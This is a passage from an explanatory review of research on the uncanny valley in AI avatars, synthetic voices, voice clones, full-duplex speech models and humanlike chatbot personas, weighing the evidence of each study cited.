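- **Low:** cartoons and sketches with exaggerated features
- **Medium:** roughly human proportions with simplified or blurred detail
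- **High:** detailed skin and humanlike anatomy

People reportedly found the high-realism avatars the most attractive and trustworthy and the medium-realism ones the eeriest. The evidence on eeriness is much weaker than the evidence on attractiveness, though the pattern would fit an uncanny valley.

An ordinary meta-analysis combines studies that compare the same two things. A network meta-analysis also uses indirect comparisons. If some studies find high-realism avatars 0.5 standard deviations more attractive than medium ones, and others find medium ones 0.1 more attractive than low ones, then high-realism avatars should be about 0.6 more attractive than low-realism ones, even if no study compared the two directly. Where direct comparisons exist, the method combines them with the indirect estimate if the two roughly agree. It also assumes that the studies are otherwise alike, so "medium"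 means much the same in all of them.

Tao and colleagues then ranked the three levels by a score called SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". With three conditions, the formula is

SUCRA = *p*₁ + *p*₂/2,

where *p*₁ is the probability that a condition ranks first and *p*₂ the probability that it ranks second. A condition that is certain to rank first scores 100%, one that is certain to rank last scores 0%, and three evenly matched conditions score 50% each.

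High-realism avatars scored 99.5% for attractiveness and 96.2% for trustworthiness. Tao and colleagues mistakenly describe these scores as the probability of ranking first. For example, a condition with a 55% chance of ranking first and a 39% chance of ranking second scores 74.5%. The score also doesn't measure the size of a difference, since a condition can be almost certain to rank first while being only slightly better than the others.

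Eight studies measured attractiveness, and high-realism avatars scored significantly higher than both medium- and low-realism ones. Eight studies also measured trustworthiness, where high-realism avatars scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than low-realism ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.09, so the true difference could be large or close to zero. The advantage over medium-realism avatars was about the same size but not statistically significant.

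Only five studies measured eeriness, and none of the differences was significant. The published numbers also seem to contradict Tao and colleagues' conclusion that medium-realism avatars were the eeriest, which they drew from those avatars' score of 74.5% in the ranking. The estimated difference was −0.16 between medium and low realism, and +0.11 between high and medium. If positive numbers mean more eeriness, as they mean more trust in the trustworthiness results, the medium avatars were the least eerie and would have ranked first because the ranking treated low eeriness as better. The scale may run the other way for eeriness, but differences this small and uncertain would not be evidence for an uncanny valley in either case.

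The three levels are also crude. Tao and colleagues scored each avatar's realism from 5 to 25 and counted everything from 12 to 18 as medium, so a narrow valley could go undetected within one category. The setting may matter too. On ordinary screens, low-realism avatars ranked above medium ones for attractiveness and trustworthiness, but in virtual reality they ranked below them. These rankings are tentative at best because they split an already small set of studies. Tao and colleagues note that research on the avatars of AI assistants remains scarce.

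People talk with an assistant's avatar rather than just rate it. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a systematic review by researchers in Bucharest, tried to cover only live interaction with characters that have a face or body and can hold a conversation. The team screened 21,897 records and kept 29 studies. They rated most of these as weak to moderate in quality, and for most they listed the presence of an uncanny valley effect as "not clear".

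Many of the 29 studies had little chance of detecting the uncanny valley effect. Several measured only how attractive people found the agent, and the review excluded agents that look like machines or pets, which removed the less human end of Mori's graph. Some of the interactions were very brief, including one in which people looked at Instagram posts for about ten seconds. The review offers a checklist for avoiding the effect, but the evidence is too weak to support detailed advice.

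The two reviews are compatible. People seem to find realistic avatars more attractive, but researchers have rarely checked whether those avatars become eerie in conversation.

### Lips, expressions and eyes

Viewers can notice faults in a talking face that a still image would not show. Poor lip timing is the easiest of these to measure. Tinwell, Grimshaw and Abdel Nabi (2015), in *The effect of onset asynchrony in audio-visual speech and the Uncanny Valley*, had 113 male students watch clips of a human actor and a character from the video game *Half-Life 2* saying "the cat sat on the mat". In some clips the sound was early or late. The students rated each clip from 1 (very strange) to 9 (very familiar).

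| Timing of the sound | Human actor | Game character |
|---|---|---|
| 400 milliseconds early | 6.19 | 3.97 |
| 200 milliseconds early | 6.43 | 4.18 |
| In time with the lips | 7.00 | 4.59 |
| 200 milliseconds late | 6.76 | 4.47 |
| 400 milliseconds late | 6.34 | 4.06 |

Bad timing made both speakers seem stranger, and early sound was worse than late sound. Broadcasting standards similarly allow sound to be up to 125 milliseconds late but only 45 milliseconds early.

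However, bad timing lowered the human actor's rating at least as much as the character's. When the sound played 400 milliseconds early, the actor's rating fell by 0.81 points and the character's by 0.62. Even with perfect timing, the character scored 2.4 points below the actor. Lip timing is worth fixing in any video, but it explains very little of why this character seemed strange.

Facial expressions also have to suit the words. In *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, Salehi, Sheshkal and colleagues (2025) built two photorealistic child avatars to help train people who interview abused children. Software generated the facial movements from synthetic speech. Seventy adults watched the avatars express joy, sadness and anger, half of them with sound and half without.

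Participants rated how much the facial expressions contributed to the avatars' realism. The average was 3.86 out of 5 without sound and 3.29 with it. People who heard the speech complained that the lips and expressions didn't match it, and one participant described a "weird mix of looking real but still obviously fake". Without sound, however, viewers often mistook anger for sadness, and one avatar's rating for anger dropped from 3.83 to 1.43.

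The voices probably account for part of this result, since both children spoke with a young woman's voice, as Salehi and colleagues acknowledge. People who watched without sound also had fewer aspects of the avatars to rate, which may have raised their scores for the faces. The main questions were about realism, so the experiment is better evidence that speech exposes faults in a face than that people find those faults eerie.

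Faults in the eyes are probably especially noticeable. *Uncanny or Not* (Waters, 2025) describes an experiment by Schwind and others in which 108 people evaluated virtual characters and spent more time looking at the eyes and mouths of the highly realistic ones. But there is little direct evidence that a wrong gaze makes an avatar eerie. Diekhof and colleagues' cross-eyed characters had other flaws too, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of gaze.

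### Copies of real people

Viewers may judge an avatar more strictly when it depicts someone they know. Liu and colleagues made a realistic and a cartoon double of each of 22 people, who took part in pairs. They recorded each person's face and voice while the pair talked, then used the recording to animate both of that person's doubles. Participants then watched and rated their own doubles, their partner's and a stranger's.

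The realistic doubles gave people a stronger sense of being with a real person than the cartoons did, but people also found them eerier and less appealing. They found their own doubles the eeriest, significantly more so than a stranger's. People who commission an AI copy of themselves may therefore find it eerier than other viewers do.

These results contradict Higgins and others' experiment, in which greater realism made characters less eerie. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies used characters unfamiliar to viewers, whereas people can compare a familiar face with their memory of the original. If that explained the contradiction, the gap in eeriness between realistic and cartoon doubles should have been larger for familiar faces. It was larger, but the difference was not statistically significant, and an experiment with 22 people could easily have missed a real effect.

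A simpler possible explanation is that the realistic doubles had more visible faults. The capture software made some of them jitter, their skin lacked details such as moles, and their hair came mostly from a library of standard styles. The experiment compared doubles made with two tools, MetaHuman and the cartoon avatar maker Ready Player Me, so it doesn't show how people would react to a realistic double without those faults.

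### When a body outclasses its movement

Many avatars now gesture as they talk, and software can generate the gestures from the speech. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Check*, tested whether the same movements look worse on a more realistic body. In their main experiment, each of 180 people watched one of seven figures:

- a photorealistic figure reconstructed from recordings of a real man
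- a detailed digital human
- a lightweight, more stylized avatar of the kind common in apps
- a simple body model with realistic surface texture
- the same kind of model without texture
- a mannequin
- a stick figure

In some clips, the figures reproduced the speaker's own recorded movements. In others, they reproduced the speaker's movements from a different point in the speech, and in the rest, software generated their movements. The team blurred all the faces so that people would concentrate on the gestures.

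People found five of the seven figures eerier with generated movement than with the speaker's own movements, all but the stick figure and the lightweight avatar. On other measures, generated movement lowered ratings most for the photorealistic figure. Its rating for humanlike motion fell by 2.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 for the stick figure, and people felt that its gestures helped them much less to understand the speech.

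This is good evidence that poor movement does more harm on some bodies than on others, because all the figures made identical movements. It also fits Saygin and colleagues' brain-imaging results for an android that looked human but moved mechanically. But photographic detail can't be the whole explanation, because generated movement also made the mannequin and the untextured body model eerier, and neither has realistic skin. A human shape may be enough to make viewers expect human movement, so removing surface detail isn't a reliable way to stylize an avatar.

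The lightweight avatar's good result also needs replicating, because the experiment included only one such avatar and about 26 people saw it, too few to rule out an effect.

Real human gestures taken from the wrong part of the speech made the photorealistic figure and the mannequin eerier than correctly timed gestures did. In a separate experiment with 131 people, the detailed digital human seemed less human with a completely still face than with a blurred or covered one. Du and colleagues suggest that a frozen face on a moving body creates its own conflict.

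### Complaints about AI actors

Public complaints about AI faces have also focused on movement. *AI脸让人生理性厌恶* (July 2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese news site Guancha about whether AI faces cause physical disgust, reported that discomfort with such faces had repeatedly trended in China. Many of the faces appear in short dramas, which attract tens of millions of viewers a day.

The article cites the Digital Beijing Science Center, which thinks these faces may fall in the uncanny valley. According to the center, software can produce fashionable features but struggles to reproduce the small changes in pupils, facial muscles and light seen in a living face. The faces also tend to combine large eyes, a narrow nose and very pale skin, which are each fashionable but can look wrong together.

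This evidence is anecdotal. The article gives no counts, and people who don't mind the faces have little reason to post about them. Some of the anger may be about cheap production or the replacement of human actors rather than the faces. The article suggests that many viewers don't realize the leading actors are artificial, so those viewers wouldn't be complaining about AI. The center's explanation is plausible, but the article describes no test of it on these dramas.

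### Which viewers react

Some people seem not to experience the uncanny valley. Waters analyzed 57 Reddit comments from 2020 to 2024 by people who described themselves as autistic. Several wrote that near-human faces had never bothered them. Others found real faces more disturbing than artificial ones, or preferred stylized faces.

Waters concludes that 75.4% of these people had atypical reactions, but the comments don't support that figure. The 75.4% includes everyone outside the 24.6% who described a typical uncanny valley effect, even people who didn't report a clear reaction either way. Only 14.0% said they were immune. The commenters had also chosen to discuss the subject, and the study had no comparison group.

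A small experiment by Feng and others, which Waters summarizes, is better evidence. It tested 26 autistic and 26 typically developing children aged five to eight, using faces that varied in realism and eye size. The typically developing children showed an uncanny valley effect and the autistic children did not. This is a reason to let users choose how realistic an avatar looks, but it's far too little evidence to justify choosing a style for autistic users.

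Age affects how well people detect synthetic faces. In Kim and Kim's experiment, accuracy fell by about six percentage points per decade of age among people using phones, and by about two among people using computers. Older people may accept faces that younger people recognize as artificial, though this doesn't show that older people find those faces less eerie. Much of the older research on game characters can't show whether reactions differ by age, because it relied on young men. All 113 people in the lip-timing experiment were male students, as were most of the 100 in the survey on which the uncanny wall is based.

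### Design rules and the evidence for them

The best-supported rule is to **keep human proportions if the skin looks photographic**. In several of the experiments on distorted faces, the same distortion looked worse on a more realistic face. A designer who wants enormous eyes should therefore simplify the skin as well. The proportions don't have to be exact, since slightly enlarged eyes can be attractive.

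The rule to **match realism across features** has moderate support. In MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's experiment, conflicting features made human faces only slightly eerier, and fully computer-generated faces were eerier than those with conflicting features. Matching features therefore won't stop a face from looking eerie if it aims at realism and falls short in every respect.

It makes sense for a moving avatar to be only as realistic as its least convincing part. If the software can't produce good gestures, a simpler figure is safer, as Du and colleagues advise. If it can, their results give less reason to avoid realism, and Tao and colleagues' results suggest that a realistic avatar will be more attractive. A team may therefore have to reconsider its choice when the software improves.

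The rule to **test in motion** has less direct evidence, because few researchers have compared the same avatars still and moving. But following it takes little effort, and a still picture could not have shown which of Du and colleagues' figures would become eerier with generated gestures. The test should use the finished product's software and typical delays, since a carefully recorded performance would hide many of the faults. It should also measure eeriness, appeal and the sense of being with a real person separately. Liu and colleagues' realistic doubles gave a stronger sense of being with a real person than the cartoons did, but they were also eerier and less appealing, so a single overall score could have hidden the problem.

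## Synthetic voices

Many AI assistants have a voice but no face. Their designers seem to have an easier choice than avatar makers, because in most experiments people find a synthetic voice less eerie the more human it sounds. The exceptions are human voices that illness or software has badly distorted and, possibly, voices that don't fit the body they come from.

### More human, less eerie

Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley*, list six earlier studies of voices presented without a face. In all six, people liked the voices more the more human they sounded, and no valley appeared.

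In one of these, published in 2018, Baird and others had 25 listeners rate 13 synthetic German male voices and a human voice for comparison. The synthetic voices came from five kinds of software, from old systems that build each sound by rule to neural networks. Likability rose steadily with human likeness, and the newer methods came much closer to human speech.

Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020), in *The Human Takes It All*, played 95 adults clips of IBM's Watson voices, the humanoid robot Sophia and real people. The more human a speaker seemed, the less eerie listeners found it. Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, had 165 people each listen to one of five voices that supposedly belonged to a service robot. Listeners found the more humanlike voices more pleasant and less eerie. People who heard those voices were also more likely to give the robot a human name and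 to imagine it with a humanlike body.

Liu and colleagues found that people can also be unusually critical of animated doubles of themselves. But *Auditory traits of "own voice"* (Kimura and Yotsumoto, 2018) found no uncanny valley when people judged reproductions of their own voices.

A steady rise doesn't prove there is no valley. The voices in a study might all be too mechanical to reach it, or they might fall on either side of it with none in between. The most mechanical voice might also be at the bottom already, so that any more humanlike voice is rated higher. Baird's and Kühne's studies included real human voices, so they covered the human end of the range, but they could still have missed a narrow valley just before it.

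### Damaged human voices

Earlier studies had not found an uncanny valley for voices, and Diel and Lewis looked for one by adding voices that those studies had left out. Their 50 listeners, all psychology students, rated healthy speakers, 15 people with severe voice disorders, artificially distorted voices and 15 synthetic sounds. The synthetic sounds ranged from the beeps of the film robot R2-D2 to commercial voices from IBM, Microsoft and Google. All the samples except the mechanical noises used the same neutral sentences, such as "The blue spot is on the key again."

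With only the healthy and synthetic voices, there was again no valley. When Diel and Lewis included the disordered and distorted voices, uncanniness no longer fell steadily as human likeness rose. The fitted curve had two dips instead of Mori's one, because both kinds of voice were much more uncanny than the synthetic ones.

The dips are good evidence that abnormal voices can be uncanny, but weak evidence for Mori's curve, in which a machine becomes unpleasant as it approaches a human. A woman with swollen vocal cords is fully human, so her voice doesn't represent a stage between machine and human. Critics have made the same objection to experiments with distorted faces. Listeners also rated the voices on a scale that combined "humanlike" with "realistic", so they could give a real person a low score for sounding odd.

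The distortion was also far more extreme than the small errors of a good speech synthesizer. Diel and Lewis write that they multiplied the basic pitch of each voice by 1,000, which can't be right, because the result would be far too high to hear. Whatever the software did, it raised uncanniness by 3.4 standard deviations.

Distorting cats' meows in the same way raised uncanniness by only 2.2 standard deviations. This fits the idea that people are more sensitive to faults in sounds they know well. But ordinary meows were already more uncanny than ordinary speech, and the distorted versions were about equally uncanny, so speech may have changed more simply because it started out less uncanny. Distortion can also make words hard to understand, and meows contain no words.

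### Which explanation fits voices

The results were evidence against the classification account. Listeners sorted the voices into human and nonhuman, and neither how long they took nor how much they disagreed predicted how uncanny a voice was. The disordered voices are the clearest counterexample, since they were very uncanny but no more ambiguous than healthy ones. The experiments on faces by Mathur and colleagues and by MacDorman and Chattopadhyay led to the same conclusion.

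In a second experiment, 35 students also rated how much each voice seemed to have a mind, to be alive and to be organic. The distorted voices seemed to have less of a mind than the healthy ones and about as much as the synthetic ones, yet they were uncannier than both. The idea that machines are uncanny because they seem to feel doesn't easily explain this. Gray and Wegner also found that a person who seems *not* to feel is unnerving, and a distorted voice may sound like such a person. That could explain the result here, but not the results for the disordered voices in the first experiment, which clearly sounded human.

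The disgust explanation fits the disordered voices well, because hoarseness can be a sign of illness. Diel and Lewis count disease avoidance among the explanations their results support, partly because deviations mattered more in voices that sounded organic. But deviations also mattered more in voices that sounded alive, and the ratings of organicness, life, mind and human likeness were so closely correlated that the experiment can't show which was responsible.

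The simplest explanation that covers both kinds of damaged voice is that people have learned what human speech sounds like and dislike large departures from it. It is also the easiest to support, because any strange voice would count as evidence for it. A stronger test would be to predict which departures sound worst. For example, Diel and Lewis suggest an experiment with bird calls. If the explanation is right, birdwatchers should find a slightly altered call more uncanny than novices do.

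Diel and Lewis conclude that modern synthetic voices escape the uncanny valley. Listeners rated one of the Watson voices about as humanlike as real people, although only 53% of their answers classified it as human. Their conclusion is reasonable for clips of about five seconds in which nothing much happens. They leave open whether a voice could become eerie later in a conversation, for instance by sounding cheerful when the user is sad.

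### What makes a voice sound wrong

A synthetic voice can have a natural tone and still sound oddly flat, or have lively intonation but never pause for breath. When Kühne and colleagues asked listeners what separates human voices from artificial ones, the listeners mentioned intonation, sound quality and emotion. These answers show what people notice, but experimenters have to change the voice to find out which faults make it eerie.

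Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy for the digital*, did so with a photorealistic woman in virtual reality. They recorded an actor in a friendly, an unfriendly and a sad scene, then made four changes to the recording:

- They silenced the breaths and other sounds between words.
- They smoothed the *pitch contour*, the rise and fall of the voice.
- They altered the *timbre*, or sound quality, as if the speaker's vocal tract were a fifth shorter.
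- They slowed the speech by a tenth.

The final analysis included 229 museum visitors, who each met the character in one scene with either the original or the altered voice. People found the altered voice unnatural, rating it 2.3 out of 7 for naturalness. Yet it did not make the character significantly eerier or less appealing, or weaken the feeling of being with another person. With about 115 people per voice, the experiment could have missed a small effect on eeriness, but probably not a medium one.

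Higgins and colleagues suggest that the altered voice kept enough of the actor's emotion to remain acceptable, or that the change in timbre made it sound like a cartoon. Because the four changes were made together, a cartoonish timbre could have made the character more charming and offset any eeriness caused by the missing breaths. The character was also fairly eerie even with the actor's real voice, so her face may have mattered more than her voice.

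There is somewhat better evidence for an effect when a voice's emotion doesn't fit its words. Diel and Lewis cite a 2001 study by Nass and others in which people disliked synthetic voices whose tone clashed with what they were saying. But people can dislike a voice without finding it eerie, and a happy voice reading bad news may just seem tactless.

| Quality | How it can go wrong | Experimental evidence |
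|---|---|---|
| Timbre | A hoarse, buzzing or metallic sound | Disordered voices were very uncanny, but they also differed in pitch and pace (Diel and Lewis) |
| Pitch contour | Flat or overly smooth intonation | Smoothing it along with three other changes did not significantly raise eeriness (Higgins and colleagues) |
| Rhythm | Even pacing or pauses in the wrong places | Only a slower overall pace, as part of the same package |
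| Breath | No breaths, or breaths at odd moments | Only silenced breaths, as part of the same package |
| Emotion | A tone that clashes with the words | People disliked the clash, but that isn't a measure of eeriness |
| Reply timing | A long gap, or an interruption | None of these experiments varied it |

Advice about breaths, pauses and reply times is therefore mostly designers' lore, though some of it may be right. In ordinary conversation, people usually reply within a few tenths of a second, and a two-second wait for a voice assistant is annoying, but not necessarily eerie. Listeners also can't judge the timing of replies from a recording that contains none.

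Adding an "um" to a synthetic voice without the intonation that normally goes with it could make the voice worse, despite the lore that hesitations make it more natural. For *Human or Robot?* (2021), Ferstl, Thomas and colleagues transcribed a man's unscripted speech, including its false starts and repetitions, and had a Watson voice read it. They point out that listeners often overlook such stumbles in a real recording but may find them jarring from a synthesizer that lacks the right intonation.

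### Voices that don't fit the body

A voice that is acceptable by itself may seem eerie when it comes from an unsuitable body. Mitchell and others tested this in 2011 by giving a robot and a real person each either a human voice or a synthetic one. People found the mismatched pairs eerier than the matched ones, whether the robot had the human voice or the person had the synthetic one.

The design is clever because it can separate a mismatch from a general dislike of synthetic voices. Let *E* be the average eeriness of a pair, with the figure first and the voice second, and let *R*, *H* and *S* stand for robot, human and synthetic. The effect of mismatch is

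*M* = (*E*ᴿᴴ + *E*ᴴˢ)/2 − (*E*ᴴᴴ + *E*ᴿˢ)/2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with a human voice scores 2 for eeriness, and that a synthetic voice and a robot's body each always add one point. Each mismatched pair then scores 3, and the robot with a synthetic voice scores 4. *M*, the mismatched average minus the matched average, is 3 − 3 = 0. People find the synthetic voice eerier, but whether it matches the body makes no difference. If the mismatched pairs instead both scored 4 and the robot with a synthetic voice only 3, *M* would be 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and only a clash between voice and body could explain it.

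This study is among the more direct evidence for the mismatch account because it didn't require distorting a face or blending two images. Its main limitation is that it used only one robot and one person, so a peculiarity of either could have influenced the result. Synthetic voices have also improved a lot since 2011, so a person speaking with one today may not seem very mismatched. Diel and Lewis cite a 2014 study by Meah and Moore as further evidence that such mismatches are uncanny.

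### Later tests of voice and appearance

Ferstl and colleagues repeated the crossed design with modern animation. They combined a detailed digital human or a robot with a human voice or a synthetic Watson voice, and with one of four styles of body movement, from full motion capture to sparse, robotic gestures. Twenty people watched 15-second clips of all 16 combinations and rated how pleasant and humanlike the character was.

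The human voice was much more pleasant than the synthetic one for both the robot and the digital human. There was no sign that the human voice made the robot worse, or that the synthetic voice did more harm to the digital human than to the robot. Ferstl and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the most realistic voice and movement available, even if the two don't match.

This may not contradict Mitchell's result, because Ferstl and colleagues didn't ask about eeriness, and a robot with a warm human voice could be both pleasant and slightly creepy. People also rated the digital human no more humanlike than the robot, perhaps because the digital human's lip movements were imperfect and the robot had no mouth. If viewers thought of both characters as artificial, neither voice would have been much of a mismatch. The study also had only 20 participants, which is few for detecting an interaction,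 even when each participant sees every combination.

In a second experiment, Higgins and colleagues instead made the face as realistic as they could. They rebuilt their character with MetaHuman software, showed it on an ordinary screen and gave it the actor's own voice, an altered version of that voice or a Watson voice. This time the voice affected people's sense of being with another person and their affinity for the character, but not their empathy. The team interprets the affinity results as support for the mismatch account.

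They fit that account, but would also fit a simple preference for natural voices. Every version of the character looked human, so Higgins and colleagues could not calculate anything like *M*. To rule out a simple preference, they would have needed a plainly artificial character that people liked better with the synthetic voice. *The Uncanny Effect of Speech* compared an artist's real face with two virtual copies, but gave each face a voice of matching realism, so it could not measure the effect of a mismatch.

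The later experiments neither overturned Mitchell's finding nor clearly confirmed it. When asked what they like, people prefer the more natural voice regardless of the body. We don't yet know whether a mismatch is still *eerie* with current speech synthesis. Finding out would take little more than repeating the 2011 design with several figures and new voices.

### Clones that pass for people

A *voice clone* is a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. Software can now make one from a short recording. Two studies published in 2025 tested whether listeners can tell AI voices from real ones. In one, Lavan and others used 40 real voices and 40 AI voices, some of them clones and the rest generic voices that didn't copy anyone. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices, 58% of the clones and 41% of the generic AI voices to be human.

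With an even mix of real voices and clones, listeners would have been right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did better with the generic voices, at about 60%. The clones sounded about as human as real people but not more so, so Lavan and others did not find the "hyperrealism" that Miller and colleagues had reported for AI faces.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid also tested whether voice clones sound like the people they copy. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. When listeners judged whether a single voice was real or artificial, they recognized the AI voices about 60% of the time. Listening for signs of a fake is therefore poor protection against a scammer who imitates a relative, particularly over a bad phone line and with an urgent story.

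Lavan and others also had listeners rate the voices' character. Both kinds of AI voice seemed more dominant than the real ones, and some seemed more trustworthy, as did the synthetic faces that Nightingale and Farid tested. As with those faces, the ratings are only indirect evidence that the voices aren't eerie.

The test suggested earlier for AI portraits, in which people rate undetected fakes and originals for eeriness, would also work for voice clones. Researchers could then tell half of the listeners which voices were artificial and ask for ratings again. Like Mori's prosthetic hand, a voice on the phone might become eerie only once the listener learns that it is artificial.

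### Models that listen while they talk

Most of these studies used recordings, whereas people have conversations with voice assistants. Until recently, a voice assistant usually worked in three stages. Software turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a synthesizer read the reply aloud. The first stage discards the user's tone of voice, and the system can't start to answer until the user seems to have finished, so the two have to take turns.

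A *full-duplex* speech model listens and talks at the same time. One way to do this is to process the conversation in very short slices of sound. For each slice, the model takes in what the user is saying and produces the next slice of its own speech, which may be silence. This lets it murmur "yeah" while the user is still talking, or stop in the middle of a word when the user interrupts. *Нова голосова ШІ модель Block вражає користувачів своєю емоціональністю* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, also works in full duplex.

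In October 2026, the payments company Block announced Dessa, a full-duplex model that runs on a high-end laptop. Its developers trained it on recorded conversation and no text. According to Block's introductory page, *Dessa*, the model learned to laugh mid-sentence, speak up when asked, and finish a thought when the other person gets stuck. In one clip, it gasps at a surprise and answers with what sounds like tearful gratitude.

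Block claims that its own model, Dessa, is the "most authentic" of its kind and compares talking with it to talking with a person. The clips are live recordings, but Block chose which ones to publish and included no listener ratings. It has offered early access to a small group of AI safety researchers, who may eventually provide some independent evidence.

Press coverage of Block's AI voice model cannot show how many listeners found the voice eerie. *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model* (Caffier, 2026), a Gizmodo article, uses "uncanny" in its headline, and *Jack Dorsey's Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren't happy* (The News International, 2026) reports complaints. In everyday English, "uncanny" can also mean impressively lifelike, and people who post about a new product may be objecting to the company, or to AI in general.

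In a Newsweek opinion article, *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) worries instead that Dessa isn't eerie enough. Callers used to know at once from a robotic voice that they weren't talking to a person. Without that signal, a warm, responsive voice could be used to reassure lonely callers or to rob them. Croucher recalls that in 2025 someone used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted five politicians, three of them foreign ministers. That fake voice only left messages, but a future one could answer questions.

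Croucher is right about the direction of change, but the sound of a voice was already a weak clue before Dessa. Listeners in the 2025 experiments could barely tell clones from people, even though those clones didn't laugh or interrupt. Full duplex removes a second clue, the awkward turn-taking that could still expose a convincing voice in a live call. The FBI advises people to listen for odd tone and word choice, but this will become less useful as the models improve. It also suggests that families agree on a secret word, which doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

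Full duplex could also create new faults, such as interrupting or laughing at the wrong moment. If people react badly to large departures from normal conversation, as they do to damaged voices, a model that gets the timing right 95% of the time might be more unsettling than one that plainly waits its turn. This is a conjecture, and short, selected clips are a poor way to test it because whoever selects them will leave out the bad moments.

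### Choosing a voice

A designer who wants to avoid eeriness has little reason to make a voice less natural. Across several languages and many kinds of synthesizer, people nearly always found the more human voice more pleasant, and the dips that Diel and Lewis found came from voices unsuitable for a commercial product. The case for a recognizably artificial voice depends instead on considerations such as users' caution and their right to know what they are talking to. *Giving Robots a Voice* (van Rijn et al., 2024) also points out that the most desirable voice for a robot may not be a human one, and describes adapting a speech synthesizer to produce voices ranging from distorted to natural.

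Matching the voice to the face deserves some attention, but less than the 2011 experiment suggests. A cartoon or robot can probably have a natural voice, since Ferstl and colleagues found that people liked the combination. A realistic face with an obviously synthetic voice is riskier, because the two don't match and people generally prefer natural voices. De Cet, Cvajner and colleagues note in *Do Your Expectations Match?* that a voice also makes people imagine what the speaker looks like. A company that adds a face to a familiar voice assistant should therefore test the pair with existing users, who may have imagined a different face.

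Expressing emotion is the riskiest part of designing a synthetic voice. A neutral voice will sometimes seem cold, but a voice that expresses the wrong emotion makes it obvious that the system has misunderstood the user. It therefore makes sense to let a system express strong emotion only to the extent that it can recognize emotion in others. Even when the emotion is appropriate, as with the tearful gratitude in Block's clip, people may be disturbed by a machine that seems really to feel it. We don't know whether a voice has this effect, because the experiments on machines that feel mostly used written descriptions.

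Designers can reasonably aim for replies at the pace of ordinary conversation, because delays are irritating. Nobody has shown that slow or very fast replies are eerie. An instant answer to a painful question might seem glib, and a pause might seem thoughtful, but these are also guesses.

In the most helpful experiment, several hundred people would talk with a current full-duplex system for 20 minutes a day over a month, all having been told that it is an AI. Researchers could randomly assign each person to natural or flattened intonation, and to immediate replies or replies delayed by a second. To keep the speaker the same throughout, they could manipulate synthetic voices trained on recordings of a single person, as Ross, Corley and Lai (2024) did in *Is there an uncanny valley for speech?*

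Participants would rate eeriness and liking separately after every few sessions. Eeriness might fade, as it did over three meetings with the android that Złotowski and colleagues tested. It might also grow, for example if people noticed that a laugh that charmed them on the first day was identical every time. Ratings of a five-second clip can't show which would happen, and the two outcomes would lead to opposite advice about how human an assistant's voice should be.

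## Human-like personas in deployed assistants

A text chatbot can seem more or less human even though it has no face or voice. Its *persona* is the name, manner, emotional style and apparent character it presents, and developers have to choose one for every assistant. A persona can affect how eerie an assistant seems, but also how much people like it, what they expect of it and how carefully they use it.

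### Three positions on personas

Many designers think a name, a friendly tone or a face makes an unfamiliar system easier to approach, because people already know how to deal with other people. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes the theory behind this view, which is that people naturally apply social rules to machines that seem human.

Critics reply that human cues lead people to expect more than the system delivers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) describes an interview study in which white-collar workers in Switzerland used three AI agents in a virtual office. One worker gave a desk robot short, precise instructions but talked to a lifelike agent named Johanna as if to a colleague, expecting it to work out what the worker meant. People could be acutely disappointed when a lifelike agent was slow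 or inaccurate, but they also tended to forgive the lifelike agents for misunderstanding an instruction.

The remaining position is that an assistant should stay recognizably artificial even when it could pass for human. The reasons have more to do with honesty and safety than comfort, so they don't depend on whether people find the assistant eerie or disappointing. Peter, West and Riemer (2025), in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, report that the latest chatbots communicate as well as most people or better. They worry about a chatbot that always seems to know what users need to hear, when those users may not realize it is artificial.

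The case for keeping artificial faces and voices recognizably artificial gets stronger as they become less eerie. Their flaws put people off but also made it clear that they were artificial, and better technology removes both the discomfort and the warning. Croucher made this argument about the robotic voice when Block released its Dessa model.

Eeriness is an unreliable warning because it depends on how a system looks and sounds, not on what its owner intends. A scammer's cloned voice can sound pleasant, while an android can seem creepy even if its owner has honest intentions. A text chatbot may not seem eerie at all. If users need to know that they are talking to a machine, someone has to tell them.

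### How people treat a machine partner

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 468 effect sizes from 146 studies. It compares people's responses to a human partner with their responses to an artificial one, such as a chatbot, virtual character or robot, that did the same job equally well. In the table, a negative *g* means people scored lower with the artificial partner.

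| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the partner acts intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible for results | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Finding the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Acting morally or feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
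| Feeling that the partner is socially present | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Relying on the partner when there is a risk | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Performing well on the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Revealing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Being satisfied with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

The first seven differences are statistically significant and the last five are not. People were less generous to machines than to humans, liked them less and thought them less competent. But they relied on machines about as much, disclosed about as much information to them and performed about as well with them.

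Zhou and colleagues checked these similarities with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that there is a difference and that there is none. The evidence for no difference was strong for reliance, task performance and self-disclosure, but ambiguous for stated trust. People may therefore say they trust machines slightly less even though they rely on them just as much.

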